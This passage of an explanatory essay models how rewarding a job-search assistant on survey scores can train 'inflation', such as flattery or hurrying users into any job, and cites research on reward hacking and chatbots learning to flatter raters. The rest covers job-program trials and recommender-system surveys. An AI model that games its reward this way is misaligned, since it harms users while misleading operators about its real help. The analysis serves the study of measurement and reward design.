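So far, *O* and *f* have been fixed features of each version, but training can change them. If a warmer goodbye makes users report higher earnings, training on the survey will favor warmer goodbyes.

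A small model shows when this becomes dangerous. Let *h* be the real help that the assistant gives, and *r* be inflation, meaning anything that raises the score without helping. In a survey, inflation might be flattery. With payroll data, it might be pushing someone to leave a useful training course for any job that starts this quarter. The score is

*h* + *kr*

where *k* is how many points a unit of inflation adds. The value to the user is

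*h* − *dr*

where *d* is the harm that a unit of inflation does.

The two kinds of change together carry a penalty of (*h*² + *r*²)/2, so doubling either one quadruples its share. This penalty would represent effort for an employee, and for a language model it can represent the training term that penalizes drift from its starting behavior.

If the reward has strength *b*, the optimizer maximizes

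*b*(*h* + *kr*) − (*h*² + *r*²)/2

A little more help adds *b* to the reward for each unit and costs *h*, so the optimizer stops when *h* = *b*. By the same reasoning, it stops adding inflation when *r* = *bk*. The user's gain is therefore

*b* − *d* × *bk* = *b*(1 − *dk*)

The gain is positive when *dk* is below 1. When *dk* is above 1, the gain is negative and a stronger reward does more harm. The table uses an invented *d* of 0.5 and a reward strength of 1.

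| Points per unit of inflation (*k*) | Help (*h*) | Inflation (*r*) | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | −0.5 |

The assistant gives the same real help in every row, but in the last row it has the highest score even though its users would be better off without it.

The measure in that last row could easily pass a validation study done before training. Suppose that inflation varies only a tenth as much as helpfulness across existing versions of the assistant, because nobody has yet rewarded inflation. With *k* at 3 and *d* at 0.5, the score would correlate at about 0.94 with the value to users. Training on the score would still make users worse off, because it would increase the inflation that used to be rare.

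*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an even smaller example, in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49 percent of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives the third 2 percent of the time. That answer has a quality of 0.4 but contains something that the reward model wrongly rewards. The three answers receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. At these frequencies, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, and average quality is 0.74. If the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, quality falls to 0.4. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same effect on a larger scale, where strong optimization moves a model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data.

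### Where the model comes from

In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how workers divide their attention between several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also drop whatever the test leaves out, such as encouraging curiosity.

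Another example is a homeowner who can easily check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's care and attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. In AI training, the equivalent would be to leave an available outcome measure out of the reward.

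Their other suggestion is to restrict what the worker can do. In the help-and-inflation model, making inflation *m* times as costly changes the user's gain to

*b*(1 − *dk*/*m*)

With *k* at 3, *d* at 0.5 and *m* at 9, the gain goes from −0.5 to about 0.83. An operator might get some of this increase by penalizing any mention of the survey during training. Having someone else send the survey might lower *k* instead.

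The economist George Baker developed the closely related idea of a distorted performance measure, which rewards the right actions in the wrong proportions. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) credits him with a geometric test. The test represents the effects of each action on the true value as one arrow, here (1, −*d*), and its effects on the measure as another, here (1, *k*). A smaller angle between the arrows means a better measure. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1 − *dk*, so the true gain turns negative once the angle passes 90 degrees.

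Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI systems. They proved that if a system has limited resources and is trained on an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, it will put too little effort into the others. They also argued that tools make this worse, because an evaluator must check how tools work together as well as each tool by itself. With 4 tools there are 6 pairs to check, and with 20 there are 190.

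Wang and Huang present the result as inevitable whatever the training method, which is true given their assumptions. It is less alarming than it sounds, because "too little" means less than the ideal allocation. As a system's resources grow, the aspects that nobody measures can improve too, just more slowly than they should. Their main model has no action that harms the user, so it can't be used to show that training makes people worse off than no training at all, as the help-and-inflation model can.

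### Why more data helps only with noise

If the operator with 100 versions surveys four times as many users, the random noise falls from $100 to $50. The shrinkage factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the winner looks $280 better than average when it is actually $224 better. With enough answers, the noise practically disappears. Any remaining mean-reverting error shrinks the differences between versions but doesn't change their order.

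A larger survey doesn't reduce differential error. In the case where the treatment group overstates more, it narrows the margin of error around the estimate of $1,725, but the true effect is still $1,000, so the operator becomes more confident in the wrong number. To find the error, the operator needs a different measurement of the same people, such as a more careful audit of a random sample.

For inflation, more data can make things worse. Budde separates the loss due to a distorted measure from the loss due to noise, and reducing noise leaves the distortion exactly as it was. In his version of the model, where the employer also bears the cost of the work, the best reward strength is

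(1 − *dk*) ÷ (1 + *k*² + risk aversion × noise variance)

Less noise makes a stronger reward worthwhile, and a stronger reward brings both more help and more inflation. The net effect is good if *dk* is below 1. An operator who strengthens the reward because the survey has become more precise, without knowing *dk*, could do more harm while feeling more confident. A precise survey also makes it easier for training to reinforce flattery, because the effect of flattery on the scores is easier to detect.

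### What the model leaves out

The help-and-inflation model assumes that every unit of inflation does the same harm. So users' gains either rise forever or fall forever as the reward gets stronger, whereas experiments often find that they rise and then fall. A small change fixes this. If harm grows with the square of inflation, the value to the user becomes

*b* − *dk*²*b*²

With *d* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, the value peaks at a reward strength of 1 and returns to zero at 2. This version is probably more realistic for flattery, since a little encouragement does job seekers no harm and may help them. In this version, a measure can also pass a trial with gentle optimization and then fail under stronger optimization.

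The model also treats help and inflation as separate activities, so doing one makes the other neither easier nor harder. In practice, a friendly tone may both make advice easier to follow and raise survey scores. Budde shows that such links can change the answer, because a measure matters for the behavior it produces, and that can't be determined from the measure alone. In one of his examples, a measure scores 0.5 out of 1 on the usual geometric test, but 0.75 once he accounts for two tasks that make each other easier.

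Nobody knows *k* or *d* in advance, and this is the hardest problem. Existing data contain too little inflation to estimate them well, and *d* depends partly on a judgment about how bad it is to flatter someone or hurry them into a job. An operator could produce inflation on purpose by training a test version hard on the survey score, then carefully check how a small group of consenting users really fared.

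## What happened when job programs were measured both ways

The examples above used invented reporting errors, but evaluators of job programs have measured real ones. In a small number of randomized trials, they estimated a program's effect on earnings twice, once from a survey and once from employers' reports to the government. The two estimates were often not close. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything except the program, so two sound sources should have given similar estimates.

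### Eight experiments

Barnow and Greenberg's 2015 article in *Evaluation Review* compares eight of these trials. The estimates from self-reports and administrative records differed substantially in all but one, although many of the differences were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | What it tested | Effect on earnings in the survey, compared with records | Probable main cause of the gap |
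|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle–Denver and Gary income maintenance (two trials) | Cash payments that shrink as a family earns more | Larger drop | Treated families underreported their earnings |
| National JTPA Study | Federal job training | Slightly larger gain | Survey earnings were higher by a similar proportion in both groups |
| New Jersey reemployment | Job-search help, training and bonuses for unemployed people | Larger gain | Treatment groups overstated more |
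| Pennsylvania reemployment | Bonuses for finding work quickly | Larger gain | Reporting errors |
| National Job Corps Study | Residential training for disadvantaged young people | $972 in 1998, against $222 | Reporting errors, plus who answered |
| Individual Training Account | How closely counselors direct people who have training vouchers | Much larger gain | Survey earnings were 1.41 times recorded earnings in one group and 1.30 times in the other |
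| UK Employment Retention and Advancement | Coaching and cash bonuses for single parents who stay in work | Larger gain | Who answered |

Evaluators had no agreed way to choose between the estimates. The New Jersey and Pennsylvania reports share three authors and came out about two years apart. In New Jersey the evaluators preferred the survey, because wage files come in calendar quarters and can't isolate the weeks just after someone claims unemployment benefits. In Pennsylvania, though, they preferred the records, because they worried about who had answered the survey. In both states they calculated costs and benefits with each source, and the programs always looked like better value with the survey data.

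The voucher evaluators also chose the survey, for the good reason that state wage files omit several kinds of work. They concluded that the more directive counseling was worth over $40,000 per person to society over a working life, for training that generally cost under $10,000. Their figure would have been far smaller if they had used the wage files.

### Job Corps

Job Corps gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 an average of eight months of schooling and vocational training, mostly at centers where they live. It cost nearly $16,500 per participant at the time of the study. Evaluators randomly assigned nearly 81,000 eligible applicants, about 6,000 of them to a control group that had to wait three years to enroll. *National Job Corps Study and Longer-Term Follow-Up Study* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2006) reports results from surveys covering the first four years and from tax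 records covering ten.

The table shows the estimated effect on annual earnings per eligible applicant, in 1995 dollars. The last two columns split the tax records by whether the person answered the four-year survey.

| Year | Survey | Tax records, everyone | Tax records, survey respondents | Tax records, nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | −$584 | −$178 | −$122 | −$404 |
| 1997 | $292 | $175 | $276 | −$232 |
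| 1998 | $972 | $222 | $401 | −$499 |
| 2000 | No survey | −$11 | $217 | −$922 |
| 2004 | No survey | −$18 | $204 | −$906 |

Both sources show the same pattern up to 1998. Participants lost earnings while they were in training, then overtook the control group. A cost-benefit analysis published in 2001 assumed that the gain in the survey's final year would last for the rest of participants' working lives, and found that Job Corps was worth substantially more than it cost. Later tax records showed that the gain had vanished by 1999 and didn't come back in either the boom or the downturn that followed. In the 2006 analysis, Job Corps cost society about $10,300 more per participant than it returned.

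Schochet and colleagues' figures for net benefit per participant suggest that the survey and the tax records differed for some reason other than the survey being wrong and the tax records being right.

| Earnings data | If the gains last | If the gains shrink by 80 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, as reported | $15,890 | −$9,638 |
| Survey, adjusted for nonresponse and overstated hours | $4,385 | −$10,300 |
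| Tax records | −$4,823 | −$10,600 |

Switching between the survey and the tax records changes the estimated net benefit of Job Corps by more than $20,000 if the earnings gains last, but by less than $1,000 if they fade at the rate seen in the tax records. If they fade at that rate, the program loses money with either source. The tax records reversed the original conclusion mainly because they covered years after the survey ended. With the adjusted survey, a decline in the gains of only 2.5 percent a year was enough to make costs exceed benefits.

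This assumes that a later survey would have shown the gain fading as fast as it did in the tax records. Schochet and colleagues point out that it would be odd if Job Corps kept raising cash-in-hand earnings more and more while its effect on formal earnings disappeared. The gain didn't fade for people who applied at 20 to 24, about a quarter of participants. It held at roughly $750 a year through 2004, and benefits exceeded costs by about $17,000 per person. That figure again assumes that the gain lasts for life, but it is based on six more years of data.

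Among people who did not answer the survey, tax records showed that those offered a place in Job Corps earned hundreds of dollars a year less than those in the control group. It is hard to see how a few months of training could do that, so a more likely explanation is that the program-group members who answered the survey were luckier or more capable than the control-group members who answered. The evaluators could detect this problem only with the tax records. About 80 percent of the sample had responded, the two groups of respondents had similar backgrounds, and the survey estimate did not change when the evaluators tried regression, reweighting and filling in the missing answers statistically.

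Barnow and Greenberg demonstrated their correction on Job Corps. Adjusting for nonresponse lowers the survey's estimate of the program's effect on earnings from $972 to $682, and adjusting for the program group's greater overstatement of earnings lowers it to $388. That is 4.2 percent of earnings, close to the 3.9 percent in the tax records. However, the correction uses the tax records to rescale the survey in each group, which almost guarantees a similar percentage, so the match is limited evidence that the correction is accurate.

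The tax records had an error of their own. They counted Job Corps students as employed during training, because the program pays students an allowance and reports it to the government. In 1996 the tax records showed the program raising employment by 10.3 percentage points, while the survey showed it lowering employment by 4.2 points. The error affected almost only the program group, and it didn't require any misreporting. The operator of the job-search assistant would have the same problem if it paid users a training stipend through a payroll and rewarded the assistant for payroll entries.

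Job Corps reduced self-reported arrests by about 16 percent, and official crime records from North Carolina and Texas gave consistent results. On earnings, though, Schochet (2014) found it difficult to say which source was more accurate (*Do Administrative Records and Survey Data Yield Similar Impact Estimates on Earnings?*). The tax records appeared to miss a lot of short-term, casual work, while survey respondents overstated their hours and nonresponse was selective.

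### The income maintenance experiments

Starting in the late 1960s, US researchers tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a family some cash and reduces the payment as the family earns more. The main worry was that people would work less. In the Seattle–Denver and Gary, Indiana, experiments, families in the treatment group reported their earnings so that staff could calculate their payments. Separate interviewers asked about work and earnings for the evaluation.

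A family that hid a job from the payment office had good reason to hide it from the interviewer too, in case somebody compared the answers. Control families had no such reason, so unreported jobs in the treatment group would look like jobs people had given up, making the program seem to discourage work more than it did.

Researchers checked the interviews against employers' wage reports from the three states involved. As they had suspected, the wage reports showed smaller reductions in earnings than the interviews did, and much smaller ones for some groups. In Seattle–Denver, they also looked for signs that who stayed in the study had biased the results, and found none.

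The Seattle–Denver evaluators still emphasized the interviews. According to Barnow and Greenberg, they doubted some assumptions in the analysis of reporting errors, and the wage reports lacked hours of work, one of their key outcomes. They also reasoned that earnings participants hid cost taxpayers about as much as earnings they never made. And most of the analysis of the wage reports came late, when switching sources would have made an enormous amount of finished work moot.

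Separating the two sets of questions didn't protect the evaluation, because people try to keep their answers consistent. If users of a job-search assistant also report their earnings to a benefits office, they may give the same answers in the operator's survey, even if the operator promises confidentiality.

### The UK retention trial

In the UK trial, the problem was who answered the survey. The trial ran in six regions of Britain from 2003 to 2007, and one of its target groups was single parents on welfare. Parents in the treatment group could get job coaching, help with training costs and substantial cash bonuses for staying in full-time work. The Office for National Statistics surveyed a subset of the treatment and control groups three times. The response rate was 87 percent after one year, 77 percent after two and 62 percent after five.

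In *Using Administrative Data to Explore the Effect of Survey Nonresponse*, Dorsett, Hendra and Robins (2018) isolated the effect of nonresponse by using tax records for the single parents on welfare and changing only which parents they included in the analysis.

| People counted | Estimated gain in 2007/08 earnings, from tax records |
|---|---|
| All single parents on welfare in the trial (6,787) | £124 |
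| Everyone selected for the survey (2,992) | £343 |
| People who answered the five-year survey (1,854) | £623 |
| The same respondents, reweighted by background | £546 |
| Reweighted by background and receipt of bonuses | £394 |
| Reweighted by background and stability of employment | £334 |

Only the £623 figure was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The people selected for the survey came from a different mix of regions than the full sample, so the fair comparison is between £343 and £623. Forgetting or lying can't explain that gap, because all the figures come from tax records. The survey answers seem to have been fairly accurate. Among respondents, Barnow and Greenberg put survey earnings at 1.13 times recorded earnings in the treatment group and 1.11 times in the control group.

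The usual checks found nothing wrong. Treatment-group members responded slightly more often, 64 percent against 60, but no background characteristic helped predict which group a respondent belonged to. Differences appeared only in outcomes after the trial began. Nonrespondents earned 84 percent as much as respondents in the control group, but only 72 percent as much in the treatment group. Treated respondents were also over 7 percentage points more likely than treated nonrespondents to have received the bonus for staying in work. Respondents received a £20 voucher, and Dorsett and colleagues suggest that people who got bonuses may have become used to doing things for a reward, or may have felt obliged to answer.

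Reweighting by bonuses or stable employment brings the estimate back into line. But the program was supposed to change both, so adjusting for them gives up the protection of random assignment. The weights also require records, which an operator with only a survey would lack. The trial's final report didn't use them.

A more innocent explanation is that the program really did help the kind of people who answer surveys more than it helped others. Dorsett and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they thought it less likely because they had no good theory of why it would happen. The difference in effects between respondents and nonrespondents was also only borderline significant. For an operator, the result is much the same either way, since the survey would overstate the program's effect across all participants.

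The two reemployment trials had a similar pattern of survey response. In Pennsylvania, 90 percent of people who applied for a bonus answered the survey, compared with 72 percent of those who didn't apply. This difference doesn't seem to have distorted Pennsylvania's earnings estimates much, so a gap in response rates is a sign of possible bias but doesn't measure its size.

### A study in which only the records showed a gain

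The results of the Health Profession Opportunity Grants didn't fit the pattern suggested by the eight experiments, in which surveys show larger gains than records unless a program pays people to earn less. In 2010 the US government funded 32 organizations to train people on low incomes for jobs in health care, and evaluators randomly assigned applicants to 42 of the local programs. Harvill, Peck and Walton (2025), in *Do Administrative and Survey Data Tell the Same Impact Story?*, found that administrative data showed a gain in earnings and the survey showed none. The effects on employment didn't differ between the two sources.

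Moves from cash jobs, such as informal home care, to hospital payrolls could be at most part of the explanation. They would raise recorded earnings even if total earnings did not rise. The Administration for Children and Families' *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG 1.0) Impact Study* (2019) found that training increased health care employment by 12 percentage points, which fits this explanation. But if many people had moved from unrecorded to recorded work, the records should also have shown a larger effect on employment than the survey did, and they didn't. Some of the rise in recorded earnings could still have come from such moves if, for instance, people gave up an informal second job.

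The gain also depended on when earnings were measured, and as with Job Corps, the program looked better early on. The agency's *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG) Short Term Impacts* reports higher earnings in the fifth quarter after people entered the study. By the twelfth and thirteenth quarters, the national employment records showed both groups earning about $5,000 a quarter.

### Why the estimates differ

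Decomposition studies split the gap between two sources into parts, such as jobs that appear in only one source and different amounts reported for the same person. They have to explain gaps in both the level of earnings and the program's estimated effect. A large gap in levels can leave the estimated effect nearly unchanged. In the JTPA study, control-group members reported 1.24 to 1.53 times their recorded earnings, depending on age and sex, but the treatment group's figures were inflated about as much, and the estimated effects from the two sources were close. In the UK trial, the levels nearly matched, but the survey still overstated the effect.

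*Decomposing Differences in Impacts on Survey- and Administrative-Measured Earnings* shows the same split within the voucher experiment. The gap in average earnings came mostly from people who had a job in the survey or the state wage file but not both, while the gap in estimated effects came mostly from people who were employed in both sources but whose earnings differed. Work in other states, self-employment and occupations that wage files cover poorly help explain why some jobs appeared in only one source, and holding more than one job helps explain why earnings differed. An operator who bought a more complete wage file might therefore find that average earnings now match the survey but the estimated benefit of the assistant still doesn't.

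A separate study suggested that people in the JTPA trial had overstated their overtime, so the evaluators cut reported overtime pay in half. This removed about a third of the gap in earnings levels between the survey and state records. They attributed about half of the remaining gap to earnings that employers hadn't reported to the states. In Job Corps, the survey's excess came more from overstated weekly hours than from overstated hourly pay or weeks worked. Nonresponse explained about a quarter of the 1998 gap in estimated effects, and much of the difference in earnings levels remained unexplained.

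Administrative records also come from several different sources. The Department of Labor's *Comparing Job Training Impact Estimates using Survey and Administrative Data* (2018) compared a survey, tax records and the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database that includes employers' quarterly wage reports. It used data on 4,777 people in a trial of two public job programs. All three sources showed that intensive services raised earnings, with the largest gain in the survey and the smallest in the directory. The directory may have missed between a tenth and a third of the jobs that people reported. Early in the follow-up period, people also reported too much pay per job and too few jobs. These errors partly cancel in total earnings, but they would matter to an operator who rewarded an assistant for the quality or number of jobs.

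### What an operator can learn from the trials

Neither source should be the default, and there is no standard percentage to subtract from a survey estimate. Surveys usually showed larger gains than records, but the income maintenance surveys exaggerated a loss, and in the health training study only the records showed a gain. The health training result also weakens a shortcut that Barnow and Greenberg propose for evaluators who have only records. Evaluators would multiply the estimated effect by the survey-to-records earnings ratio from a similar earlier study and treat the result as an upper bound. Like Barnow and Greenberg's correction for survey estimates, this method assumes that the records are equally incomplete for both groups.

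The operator should choose the main source before seeing any results and write down why. The New Jersey and Pennsylvania evaluators each had a sensible reason for their choice, and an operator who wants a good result will also find a sensible reason to use whichever source gives one.

Most of these trials compared a program with ordinary services, whereas an operator usually compares two versions of the same assistant. Even when two groups have had similar experiences, their survey errors may not cancel. The voucher trial is the closest to the operator's situation, since both groups compared had vouchers and differed mainly in their counseling, and it had one of the worst imbalances. The ratios of survey earnings to recorded earnings were 1.41 and 1.30, so the survey would show the first group earning 8 percent more even if recorded earnings were identical.

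The trials can't show how large such an imbalance would become under training, because no one was adjusting the programs to raise the evaluators' survey results. Job Corps had performance standards, but counselors gained nothing if a participant exaggerated to an interviewer years later. Gratitude, bonuses and benefit rules distorted the answers as side effects, which the programs' designers didn't try to increase or reduce. An optimizer rewarded on the survey would favor any version of a program that increased these distortions.

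## How recommender systems turned surveys into a ranking signal

Evaluators of job programs used surveys to judge a program after it had run. Social media and video companies also put survey answers into the formula that decides what each person sees. The software that applies this formula is called a recommender system. Companies tune it toward people's answers, a kind of optimization that the job trials lacked.

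Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence on this practice in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They also held a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Some of their findings come from published or leaked experiments, and others come only from statements by companies they don't name.

### From rare answers to a score for every item

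Most large platforms rank posts and videos mainly by predicted engagement. They estimate how likely a person is to click, like, comment or keep watching, multiply each estimate by a weight, and add up the results. Every visit produces more data on clicks and viewing time, but platforms survey only a few users and ask them about a tiny part of what they see. A platform takes five steps to turn these survey answers into a score for every item.

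1. Draw a random sample of users and items. A small minority of users produces most likes and comments, and organized groups sometimes report a post just to bury it. Random sampling limits both problems, though people can still ignore the question.
2. Ask the question. An item-level survey is about one post or video, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A user-level survey is about a session, a week or the platform as a whole.
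3. Train a model to predict the answers from features of the item, the user and the user's engagement. The model then estimates what everyone else would have answered about everything else.
4. Add the prediction to the ranking formula, with its own weight.
5. Test the new formula on a random group of users, usually for one or two weeks. Companies also compare users with a holdout group that goes without new features, typically for 6 to 12 months.

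User-level answers are mostly useful in the last step. If someone says they had a bad week on the platform, the answer doesn't show which of several thousand posts was responsible, so a model can't easily use it to learn how to score a single post.

A very simple ranking formula might be

score = chance of a click + *w* × predicted chance of satisfaction

Suppose a viewer has a 10 percent chance of clicking on a gossip video and a 30 percent chance of being satisfied with it. For a cooking lesson, the chances are 6 percent and 70 percent. If each video's score is the chance of a click plus *w* times the chance of satisfaction, the gossip video ranks first when *w* is zero. When *w* is 0.2, the cooking lesson ranks first, with a score of 0.20 to the gossip video's 0.16. But this viewer never answered a survey, so the formula uses a model's prediction of satisfaction. If the model wrongly predicts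 a 55 percent chance of satisfaction with the gossip video, that video scores 0.21 and ranks first again.

### Errors in the predictions

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Predictions that weak account for only 4 percent of the variation in answers. If the platform showed a viewer the highest-scoring of 100 items, the item's predicted answer would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but on the usual assumptions the viewer's real answer would be only

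0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5

standard deviations above average. That is still worth having, since the platform collects the gain on every item it shows. Part of the shortfall is also unavoidable, because one person's answer to one question is noisy and no model could predict it perfectly.

Errors that favor particular kinds of content do more damage, because the ranker promotes whatever the model overrates. Professional video makers then have a reason to produce more of it. A correlation measured before the launch can't reveal this, just as a validation study done before training can miss inflation. A similar gap lets chatbots learn to flatter the people who rate them. Several platforms at the workshop said that the same model did better on some kinds of content than others, for example on cats than on politics or the reverse, so they might need to collect extra survey answers where it did badly.

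The wording of the question also matters. Participants said people often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People also rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering one negative option and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Some platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with the quality scores they already had. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an innocuous question can help a company justify a controversial decision to show less of some content. A question chosen this way may still improve a feed, but the agreement between its answers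 and the older scores is not independent evidence that those scores are right.

### What the surveys changed

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, and has said it trained a model on the answers "to predict potential survey responses for everyone". In 2019, its engineers described how they use such predictions in ranking. Facebook has disclosed models that predict whether people will find a post "worth your time" or inspirational. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

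Facebook's "good for the world" answers also exposed a problem with the existing ranking. An internal analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, were rated good for the world less often than average and bad for the world more often.

Companies mostly want to know whether surveys improve retention, or whether people keep coming back. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others didn't, depending on the wording and how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that surveys can increase retention, but in the body of the review they say they know of no clear public evidence on this.

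There is better evidence for quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, then recovered and exceeded the comparison group's by three months. The usual test of one or two weeks would probably have favored the worse version both times, so a platform can't assume that early results will last.

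Companies often base the final decision about a ranking change on retention, even when the ranking formula includes survey predictions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in a ranking formula from the results a company uses to approve a launch, and from company-wide goals such as the number of daily users. A company that keeps only the survey terms that bring people back is still optimizing for return visits, even though it ranks partly by satisfaction.

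### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and stated preferences differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions that included how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

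The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
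| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. But participants said they liked its selection only slightly better overall than the tweets they would have seen in date order, and they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets in date order.

The researchers then built a third list for each person from the ten or so tweets that person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. Compared with the algorithm's list, it contained less anger and less partisan content, and it made readers happier. But the reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, apparently because people dislike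 insults mainly when they are the target. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

Milli and colleagues built their list from people's real answers, so it avoids the prediction errors that a platform would face at a correlation of 0.2. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, whereas a platform could search more widely for civil tweets from the other side. Nobody used the new list day after day, so the study can't show whether it would have left people better off or kept them on Twitter.

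### Satisfaction, well-being and coming back

Someone can enjoy every video in a two-hour session and still wish they had gone to bed. Item-level surveys measure the enjoyment, but a measure of well-being should also reflect the lost sleep. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* draws the same contrast for chatbots between satisfaction in the moment and effects that build up with repeated use.

Platforms have tried to measure well-being directly, with little success. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate ranking changes meant to promote "meaningful social interaction". It found no difference in well-being between people who had the changes and a group that went without them for six months. When Instagram hid the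 number of likes on posts, 2 percent fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavorably with others, but well-being didn't change.

Effects this small need very large surveys. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each of the two groups needs about

16 ÷ *d*²

answers. That is about 6,400 people per group for an effect of 0.05, and 160,000 for an effect of 0.01. A large platform can manage this for a few important tests, but a job-search assistant with a few thousand users could not.

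A small average effect could still matter. If a change harmed 5 percent of users and didn't affect the rest, an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations would mean an average effect of one standard deviation on the people harmed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also miss any effect on what creators produce, because users in both groups see posts by the same creators.

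One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". For instance, a platform can reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but it is quite difficult to raise their general well-being. An operator would probably do better to base the reward on a specific experience and occasionally ask broad well-being questions to check for harm.

Retention is much easier to measure than satisfaction or well-being because the platform records it for every user. But people return for many reasons. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues recruited 2,743 American users and paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left reported greater life satisfaction and more time with family, yet most went back afterward. They may have returned out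 of habit, because their friends were there, or because they cared about things other than life satisfaction. Each return raises measured retention equally, whatever the reason.

Choices inside a product can be just as hard to interpret. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two default settings for the option to hide like counts. When the option was off by default, 0.72 percent of users turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35 percent left it on. The default had such a large effect that neither figure is a clean measure of how many people wanted to hide like counts.

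### Instagram's survey and its counts of broken rules

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of users about bad experiences on the app. Instagram's internal report (2024), now a court exhibit, calls this the BEEF survey, after the company's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. The survey covered 22 problems, and each person answered questions about five chosen at random. Of those who answered, 51.6 percent had experienced at least one of their five in the past week, as had 54.1 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds.

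The share with any of the 22 problems was presumably higher still. But the list included crashes and too many ads as well as bullying and sexual advances, so 51.6 percent is not a rate of serious harm. Figures for individual problems are more informative. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (Rozen, 2026) describes a deposition by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, that became public in February 2026. According to the deposition, 19 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said in a 2021 survey, apparently the same one, that they had seen unwanted nudity, and about 8 percent said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to.

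Meta, which owns Instagram, also counts how often users view content that breaks its rules, and those counts are far lower than the survey figures. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, argued that the gap showed its definitions of harmful content were flawed. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in the deposition. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, stressed that the 19 percent came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts.

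Part of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose 1 in 10,000 posts that people view contains forbidden nudity, and a teenager views 2,000 posts a week. If the nudity is spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18 percent

With these invented numbers, a company could report that 0.01 percent of views break the rule while nearly a fifth of users report seeing nudity, and both reports would be true.

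Surveys can also capture harms that a count of rule-breaking posts misses. Mosseri said that most sexually explicit images arrive in private messages, and that the company must weigh users' privacy before reviewing them. In the BEEF survey, people who had received unwanted sexual advances said that 68.6 percent of those advances came by direct message. A count of rule-breaking posts can't include messages that nobody checks, and a message can be an unwanted advance without breaking any rule. Béjar's argument is strong here because only the recipient knows whether an advance was unwanted.

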